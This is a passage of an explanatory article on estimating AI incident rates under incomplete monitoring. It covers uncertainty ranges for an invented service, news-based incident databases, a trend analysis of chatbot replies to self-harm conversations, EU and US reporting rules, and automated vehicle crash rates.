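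The log-normal distribution suits k because it excludes negative values and gives k the same chance of being below 0.5 as above 2. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distribution for public estimates of AI harm and exposure. If the 95% range for k is 0.5 to 2, the standard deviation of ln k is ln 2/1.96, or 0.354.

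Percentiles combine the uncertainties into one range, as Rubin's rules did for multiple imputation. *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random* describes a method that uses both. For each drawn value of the unknown quantity, the analyst imputes the missing data, combines the results by Rubin's rules, and adds random error. The analyst then takes percentiles across the draws.

The order of the corrections can matter. *Estimating uncertainty in observational studies of associations between continuous variables* follows the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's advice to correct errors in the reverse of the order in which they arose. In AI monitoring, a customer's settings determine whether a conversation is recorded before any software classifies it, so the analyst should correct the software's errors first. Suppose six of the 21 agent incidents had been false alarms. Removing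 them leaves 15, which scale up to 50. Scaling up first gives 70, and subtracting six leaves 64, which is too high because the false alarms were scaled up too. If the only classification errors are missed incidents, the order doesn't affect the estimate, because both corrections are multiplications.

### The result for the invented service

A hand calculation comes close to the simulation and shows where the uncertainty comes from. With d for the detection factor of 39/30, or 1.3, the estimated annual count is

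(30 + 50k) × d = 80 × 1.3 = 104

The analyst works out how far the count would typically move if only one input were uncertain, and then adds the squares:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Standard error | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio k | 50 × 1.3 × 0.354 | 23.0 | 52% |
| Missed detection | 80 × 5.7/30 | 15.2 | 23% |
| Estimated rates in recorded use | 1.3 × √(35² × 1.4/15 + 5² × 0.2/45) | 13.9 | 19% |
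| Chance in the unseen incidents | √(50 × 1.3) | 8.1 | 6% |
| All four | √(23.0² + 15.2² + 13.9² + 8.1²) | 31.9 | 100% |

The 95% range is 104 ± 1.96 × 31.9, or roughly 40 to 165.

The simulation gives a range of about 60 to 195, with a median near 100. The range extends further above the median than below it because doubling k from 1 adds 65 incidents, while halving it removes only 33. No simulated total can fall below 30, since every round includes the known incidents. Mengesha and colleagues similarly cut off any draw of harm below the number of incidents already on record. The hand calculation has no such limit, and a wider range for k would push its lower end below 30. The company should publish the simulated range and use the hand calculation as a check.

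The simple estimate of 50 incidents had a range of 39 to 61, which barely overlaps the new range. The old range accounted only for chance, not for differences between the products, uncertainty in k, or missed incidents.

*Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* calls a range like this a *simulation interval*. It lacks the guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval, because its accuracy depends on whether the analyst chose sensible distributions.

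### Data, judgement and shared causes

The company's own data determine the distributions for the recorded rates. They also determine the detection factor if monitoring and user reports are independent, which is a judgement. In the earlier example where conspicuous incidents tended to reach both sources, recorded use contained 60 incidents instead of 39. The corrected total would then be 160, and running more simulation rounds would not reveal this.

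The distribution for k is almost entirely a judgement. Researchers usually take such quantities from outside sources such as validation studies, according to *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*. When no such sources exist, the analyst has to ask experts. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* proposes that experts first go through a checklist of features that could cause bias, then mark a range on a scale. For an AI company, the checklist could cover which customers switch telemetry off, which tools their agents can use, and whether anyone supervises those agents.

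The estimate depends on the distribution's shape as well as its endpoints. *Estimating uncertainty in observational studies* used uniform distributions where no data existed, making every value in a range equally likely. A uniform distribution from 0.5 to 2 has a mean of 1.25, so it would raise the company's average estimate to 120.

The easiest mistake in a simulation is to draw related inputs independently. Suppose the analyst splits the unrecorded use into ten industries of equal weight and draws a separate k for each. High and low draws mostly cancel out, so the standard error from k falls from 23 to about 7 and the hand-calculated range shrinks to 58–150, even though the company has no new data. Customers in different industries probably refuse logging for similar reasons, so if k is high in one industry, it is likely to be high in the others. The analyst should draw one k per round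 for all ten industries, perhaps with a small separate variation for each. The analyst should also draw the detection factor once per round and use it for both recorded and unrecorded incidents.

Independent draws can also make a result look too uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues ask whether chatbots' harmful replies to Americans seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm became rarer per conversation between 2024 and 2025. They multiply exposure by the share of bad replies to estimate harm, using OpenAI data for both. If the exposure estimate is too high, the harm estimate is too high by the same factor, and the error cancels in the rate. But their simulation draws harm and exposure independently, so the error does not cancel. The simulation gives a weight of 59% to "mitigating" (more use, but less harm per use) and 32% to "unclassifiable". If the same exposure error entered both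 estimates and the total uncertainty about harm stayed as they set it, their formulas would give about 80% and 15%.

### Where to spend the next effort

About half of the variance in the invented company's estimate comes from k, so studying unrecorded use would narrow the range most. Halving the uncertainty in ln k, which would give k a range of about 0.7 to 1.4, would narrow the hand-calculated range from 40–165 to 55–153. Halving the uncertainty about detection would narrow it only to 47–161.

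An audit of harmless lapses, which occur about once in a thousand recorded conversations, could provide that much information about k, provided that serious incidents have the same k as lapses. If k is near 1, auditors would need to check about 32,000 unrecorded conversations.

Recording more use would work about as well. If the company recorded half of its agent conversations instead of 30%, and found incidents at the same rate, the range would be about 56 to 152, even with no new knowledge of k. This leaves fewer incidents for k to multiply and improves the estimated rates. The variance shares don't include costs, so the company still has to compare the cost of an audit with that of persuading customers to turn on logging.

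For a more complicated model, the analyst can estimate each input's share of the variance by fixing that input at its central value, rerunning the simulation and measuring how much the variance falls. The shares also depend on the assumptions. If incidents cluster so that their variance is four times the Poisson value, the contributions from the recorded rates and from chance both quadruple. The recorded rates would then account for 43% of the variance and k for 29%, so a longer record with more separate episodes would become the most useful data to collect.

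### When separate scenarios are better

A single range works well when an unknown could plausibly take any value between two ends, but badly when it has two very different possible values. Suppose the company had lost all its logs for one fortnight just after an update. Either the update was harmless and the fortnight had about four incidents, like any other, or it was faulty and caused about 100. The year's total is then about 104 or about 200. If the simulation picks one of the two cases at random in each round, the average is about 152, which is wrong in both cases. The company should publish two ranges and say what evidence would decide between them.

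Separate results are also better when analysts disagree about how an error works. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* reports three analyses with different assumptions about how people misreport what they eat. An AI company could likewise run analyses with different assumptions about zero-retention customers if its security staff expect more misuse among them while its sales staff expect fewer mistakes.

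Sometimes it is better not to give an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give one if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or if experts can't agree. The company could still publish its count of 30 known incidents as a minimum.

### Is a range with a judged k too subjective?

A possible objection is that half of this range's variance comes from an opinion about k. Two careful analysts could choose different distributions for k and publish different ranges from the same logs, whereas a fixed formula gives the simple range of 39 to 61 from the data.

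But leaving k out fixes it at 1, as the single estimate of 80 did, and that is also an opinion. With k fixed at 1 and everything else unchanged, the company's hand-calculated range would be 61 to 147. Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* similarly says that correcting data with one fixed set of error rates implies that those rates are right and leads to overconfidence. Greenland (2005), in *Multiple‐bias modelling for analysis of observational data*, argues that when standard errors are small, readers who have to judge errors other than chance informally often do so poorly. A large AI service will often have small standard errors.

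The objection is still a good reason to publish the results under other distributions of k. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* used both a narrow and a wide distribution to re-examine a trial of screening for osteoarthritis. The wide one gave wider intervals but the same overall trend. The invented company should also vary the centre of its distribution. The earlier breakdown of unrecorded agent use by reason gave a k between 0.7 and 2.9. If the distribution were centred on 1.4, the estimate would be (30 + 50 × 1.4) × 1.3 = 130 instead of 104.

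### A checklist for a published rate

Health statisticians already have a standard for publishing estimates made from incomplete data, the *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016). One of its 18 items is to state which sources of uncertainty the analysis included and which it left out. Stevens and colleagues point out that following the list gives informed readers what they need to judge an estimate, but doesn't make the estimate good.

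Two papers on self-driving cars add recommendations that also apply to AI. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an "evaluation contract" that specifies the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use and how the data were generated. They warn that comparisons between periods must account for changes in reporting rules, such as California's. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo call for developers to publish mileage, justify their reporting period and allow independent review. Waymo already publishes its mileage and would look good by this standard, but the advice is sound for any company that could otherwise choose a reporting period that leaves out a bad month.

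The invented company could publish an estimate of about 104 incidents a year, or 1.04 per million conversations, with a 95% simulation interval of 60 to 195 incidents. Beside it should stand these details:

| Item | Entry for the invented service |
|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Confirmed loss of data or money, or harm to a person, caused by a reply or an agent's action |
| Exposure unit | Conversations, 100 million in the year, counted separately from the telemetry |
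| Coverage by stratum | Consumer app 90%; older agent model 50%; newer agent model 17% |
| Changes in monitoring during the year | Some agent customers gave up zero retention, which added 2 million recorded conversations |
| Detection accuracy | 30 incidents known in recorded use, about 39 estimated (range 30 to 50), assuming that monitoring and user reports are independent |
| Reporting cut-off date | Includes incidents that the company learned of by 31 March of the following year |
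| Assumption about unrecorded use | k between 0.5 and 2, centred on 1, by judgement |
| Tipping point | The estimate exceeds a limit of 100 incidents if k is above 0.94 |

When the company allowed for missed incidents, the tipping point fell from 1.4 to 0.94. The service would therefore stay within the limit only if unrecorded use were slightly safer than recorded use.

Stevens and colleagues also ask anyone who updates an estimate to explain why it changed. If the company improves its detection next year and finds 45 incidents in the same amount of recorded use, it should recalculate this year's figure using what it has learned about missed incidents before it claims that its agents have become more dangerous.

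## Estimating rates from outside with public data

The invented company can narrow its range by auditing customers or recording more of their use. Outside researchers can do neither and have no logs, so they must get both the number of incidents and the exposure from public sources. The incidents come mostly from news stories. Researchers have to piece together the exposure from surveys, press releases and market research, if anyone has published such figures.

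### Incidents that reach the news

Two of the best-known public databases are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them in 2026, the first held 1,460 incidents and the second 9,218.

Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them into incidents. Only 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions, so the count could fall just because a few of them have less time to read the news. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles, and it may enter an event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

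Duplicates can make up most of a small count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

Most incidents probably never reach either database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell others. The report then has to reach the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The chances of getting through these six stages multiply, so if one kind of incident is twice as likely as another to get through each stage, it is 64 times as likely to end up in the database. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on American social media has a good chance of inclusion, while a credit-scoring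 model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has very little.

### The denominator problem

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. In hiring, for example, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but employers don't have to disclose when they use AI in screening, so outsiders don't know how many hiring decisions it affects.

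In health care, even choosing the unit of exposure is difficult. A hospital could count every output of its AI models, every clinical decision that used one, or every patient visit during which a model was running. A single visit can trigger hundreds of outputs that no doctor sees, so the rate per output will look far lower than the rate per visit. Hospitals could count the decisions if electronic health records marked which ones AI had informed, but most records don't. Santoro also wants exposure broken down by race, gender and insurance status, because an average over all patients can hide a high rate in one group.

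### A news database compared with mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few uses of AI for which researchers can check how well a news-based count works. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20.

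The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases adapted from epidemic surveillance, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". They did this once with the database and once with the state's reports, and got the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is therefore

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

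This poor result was partly unavoidable, because the two sources could not agree in 46 of the 85 months analysed (the paper counts 85, although its dates span only 74). The database had no incidents in those 46 months, which automatically put them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". California's reports could never give that phase because the state had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months the sources agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The database series also appears to include crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, neither of which the state's reports would contain.

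Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can learn more from the same database. They excluded the Tesla crashes, read the remaining reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in California as shown by an incident in June 2022, and the October 2023 incident after which Cruise left the market. The last two fall within about six months of shifts in the state's collision counts that a statistical analysis of the database had not detected.

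This is weaker evidence than the kappa, because the experts seem to have been the researchers themselves, who had presumably already seen the state's data, and they calculated no agreement score. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the turning points they found are changes in how much the cars drove, not in the risk per mile. When they divided monthly incidents by mileage, the rate appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat, but chance could easily have produced the fall (p = 0.27).

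Deepfakes, which are fake images, videos or voices made with AI, have no equivalent of mileage. Abraham and colleagues instead used the stars that users had given to eight deepfake software projects on GitHub, halving the value of each star every 24 months. Starring a project is much like bookmarking it, and nobody knows how many deepfakes each star represents. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. This result also held with shorter half-lives. Those months met the criteria for "endemic mitigated" under the full six-phase rules, but the researchers labelled them "endemic unmitigated" because they saw no proof that any outside intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level.

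### A method for estimating trends

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate whether harm per use is rising or falling without access to company logs. Their paper shares three authors with Abraham and colleagues' paper, and Santoro advises the project behind both, so the three sources are not independent.

The method starts with a *monitoring question* that has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The subject and the opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the incident. If the question is too narrow, a database search will find few full matches and many partial ones. For example, a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would partially match many cases involving adults or suicide attempts.

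The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | User numbers, market shares and a developer's survey of its own traffic |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors |
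| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains | Data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks |

Three of the five worked cases end without a classification. In the data breach case, Mengesha and colleagues used an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations sent data to Verizon, and most of the sector's breaches had no recorded firm size. Exposure was even harder to estimate, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and many failed attacks go unreported.

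When the analyst does make an estimate, they express its uncertainty as a factor u. A factor of 2 means that the 95% range runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, on the same log-normal distribution used above for k. The analyst chooses u by judgement, and the paper gives no formal rule for it. A simulation then draws harm and exposure for both periods. A draw is "mitigating" if use rises but harm per use falls, "escalating" if both rise, "concentrating" if use falls but harm per use rises, and "receding" if both fall. Changes of less than about 5% count as unclassifiable.

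### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is the one mentioned earlier, about Americans seeking support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No company publishes the number of such conversations, or the number in which the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated both for 2024 and 2025 in four steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States.
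2. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from roughly 75% to 60% over the period. Dividing by this share gives American users of all chatbots, about 34 million a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. Mengesha and colleagues took the October 2025 figure from OpenAI for suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% of weekly users, and applied it to every week of both years and every chatbot. They counted one conversation per affected user per week.
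4. From OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The two drops follow the release of GPT-5 and its October update.

The following reconstruction assumes steady growth in American users between 34 million in January 2024, 72 million in January 2025 and 243 million in December 2025:

| Period | Average weekly users (millions) | Conversations seeking support (millions) | Undesirable share | Harmful conversations (millions) |
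|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51 | 4.0 | 60% | 2.4 |
| January–July 2025 | 119 | 5.4 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August–September 2025 | 189 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 227 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.4 |
| All of 2025 | 157 | 12.3 | 33% | 4.1 |

These totals match the published totals of 4 million and 12 million conversations, of which 2.4 million and 4 million were harmful. "Harmful" describes the chatbot's reply and doesn't mean the user came to harm. The number of harmful conversations rose by about 70%, but the total tripled, so the harmful share fell by about 45%.

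Uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure give the weights mentioned earlier: 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. In about 82% of the simulated draws, harm per conversation fell while use rose. In about 14% both rose, and 4% were too close to call. Mengesha and colleagues subtract the share of draws in which harm per conversation rose from the share in which it fell, and treat only this difference, about 69%, as classifiable. The rest becomes "unclassifiable", which is why that weight is so large. The adjustment is a sensible way to avoid overconfident labels, but the probability that harm per conversation fell, given these inputs, is about 82%, not 58.6%.

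The database search added little support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, fewer than the three per period that the paper's procedure requires for a trend. It had 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events. Two entries accounted for nearly all of these events, and one of the two was about OpenAI's announcement, so it isn't independent evidence for an estimate that uses the same announcement.

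OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms in its 0.15% figure to detect enough of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand and missed nobody, the true share would be 0.05%. OpenAI also expects its definitions and methods to change, so later figures may not be comparable with this one.

### When a stable bias cancels

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than absolute figures, because a bias that stays the same cancels when the analyst compares two periods. Let c₁ and c₂ be the shares of true incidents that appear in public sources in the first and second period. Then

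recorded change = true change × (c₂ / c₁)

A source that always misses 96% of incidents gives the right trend on average, but a source whose coverage changes does not. Suppose outsiders follow the invented service through the news. Its incidents rise from 104 in one year to 208 in the next because use doubled while the risk per conversation stayed the same.

| Share of incidents in the news | Incidents in the news | Apparent change in the incident rate |
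|---|---|---|
| 4% in both years | 4, then 8 | None |
| 4%, then 2% | 4, then 4 | Halved |
| 4%, then 8% | 4, then 17 | Roughly doubled |

A widely reported lawsuit could plausibly double press coverage. Comparing counts from two periods doesn't remove the effect of chance either. With counts as small as 4 and 8, the true rate could have fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level or risen to 4.5 times that level.

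In the self-harm example, an error in exposure largely cancels out, so the harmful share would be the same if only 0.05% of users were in distress throughout. The 45% fall therefore depends almost entirely on step 4, the assumed quality of the replies.

Those assumed shares come from tests that OpenAI made deliberately hard. OpenAI writes that error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic", so the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are probably much too high. The trend would still be right if the tests exaggerated every model's errors by the same factor. OpenAI's own figures give some support for this in the last step, from the August version of GPT-5 to the October one, where undesirable replies fell by an estimated 65% in real traffic, close to the 60% fall implied by the assumed shares.

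The earlier change from GPT-4o, the older default model, to GPT-5 matters more because it determines the 60% used for 19 of the 24 months. Clinicians who graded replies to difficult self-harm conversations found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If the October share was 8%, this implies about 17% for GPT-4o instead of 60%. The clinicians used a different set of conversations and often disagreed with each other (agreement on such gradings was 71% to 77%), so 17% is no more certain than 60%, but using it changes the result considerably.

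Another problem is that, as ChatGPT's market share fell, the estimate relied more on the assumption that other chatbots behave like it. Gemini, its largest competitor, had published no comparable figures by May 2026. If other chatbots had 40% of use from August 2025 and still gave undesirable replies 60% of the time, the total for 2025 would be 5.4 million harmful conversations instead of 4.1 million.

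The following table applies the paper's formulas, with its uncertainty factors unchanged, to both alternatives:

| Assumption | Fall in harmful share | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 45% | 59% | 32% | 10% |
| Other chatbots did not improve | 27% | 29% | 59% | 12% |
| GPT-4o's undesirable share was 17% | 15% | 13% | 78% | 8% |

Harm per conversation still falls in both alternatives, but "unclassifiable" becomes the leading result. An uncertainty factor of 2 for harm was meant to cover such errors, yet replacing a single assumption with another reasonable one changes the classification.

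Comparing whole years also hides changes within each year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier labels a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change. Under the assumptions in the reconstruction above, harmful conversations in their own example rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to 640,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 in December. The annual totals show only a 70% increase. A quarterly comparison would have shown the reversal, although the reversal's timing comes from the assumed dates of the model updates, not from observed conversations.

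### What the law makes developers report

Current laws mainly require reports of individual incidents. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days to the authorities of the country where it occurred. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes remote biometric identification and some AI in regulated products. Article 72 requires providers to monitor these systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it prescribes no method for analysing the data.

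The European Commission opened a consultation on how companies should report serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a field for the estimated number of users affected, but none for the total number of users or the share of use that the provider monitors. An authority could therefore count incidents from the forms but not calculate a rate. The form also has fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the provider sent the report, so the authority could correct for reporting delays.

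In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the Act's classification rules and main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Articles 72 and 73 were not postponed. According to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, they apply from the general start date of 2 August 2026.

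The duty to report has therefore formally taken effect before the rules that define which systems it covers. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats the duty as already binding for some Annex I products. Others could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. Until this is settled, a low number of reports would be poor evidence that incidents are rare.

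Coverage will keep changing after 2028. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. As new and redesigned systems replace exempt ones, the number of reports will probably rise even if no system becomes more dangerous. An analyst who interpreted that rise as an increase in risk would make the error with c₂/c₁ described above.

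Reports will also go to different bodies. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under Article 55, using a separate form described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Some providers of high-risk systems must also report to the AI Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Mengesha and colleagues write that no EU body has a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

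American state laws are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models. The laws cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and do not require the reports to be made public. Mengesha and colleagues mention no duty under either law to disclose how much people use the models or how much of that use the developer monitors.

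*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* calls the absence of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap. A modest improvement would be to require that each year's incident reports come with the exposure and coverage entries from the checklist for a published rate. Developers could provide these totals without revealing any customer's conversations.

### Vehicles, where mileage is available

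Mandatory crash reporting in the United States lets outsiders estimate how the crash rate of automated vehicles is changing, even with only a rough figure for miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes of automated vehicles in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them involving property damage rather than injury. The count nearly doubled, but the vehicles drove about three times as far, so reported crashes per mile fell by roughly a third.

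The national mileage is itself an estimate. An industry association publishes running totals, but they don't match calendar years and the latest ends in May 2025. For the rest of that year, Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's announced mileage. They used two figures for Waymo's share of the industry, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports, and averaged the results. This gave 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, for rates of 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024 and about 5.5 in 2025.

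Using only the 49% share would lower the 2025 rate to about 4.4, and using only the 68% share would raise it to about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the conclusion holds even if the mileage estimate has a large error. The published weight for "mitigating" is 91%, compared with 58.6% for the chatbots, mainly because the uncertainty factor for NHTSA's count is only 1.1. The count is still somewhat uncertain because several companies may report the same crash. California's rules remove the doubt about mileage for the cars they cover by requiring each company to report its own miles, so outsiders can calculate a company's rate without estimating market share.
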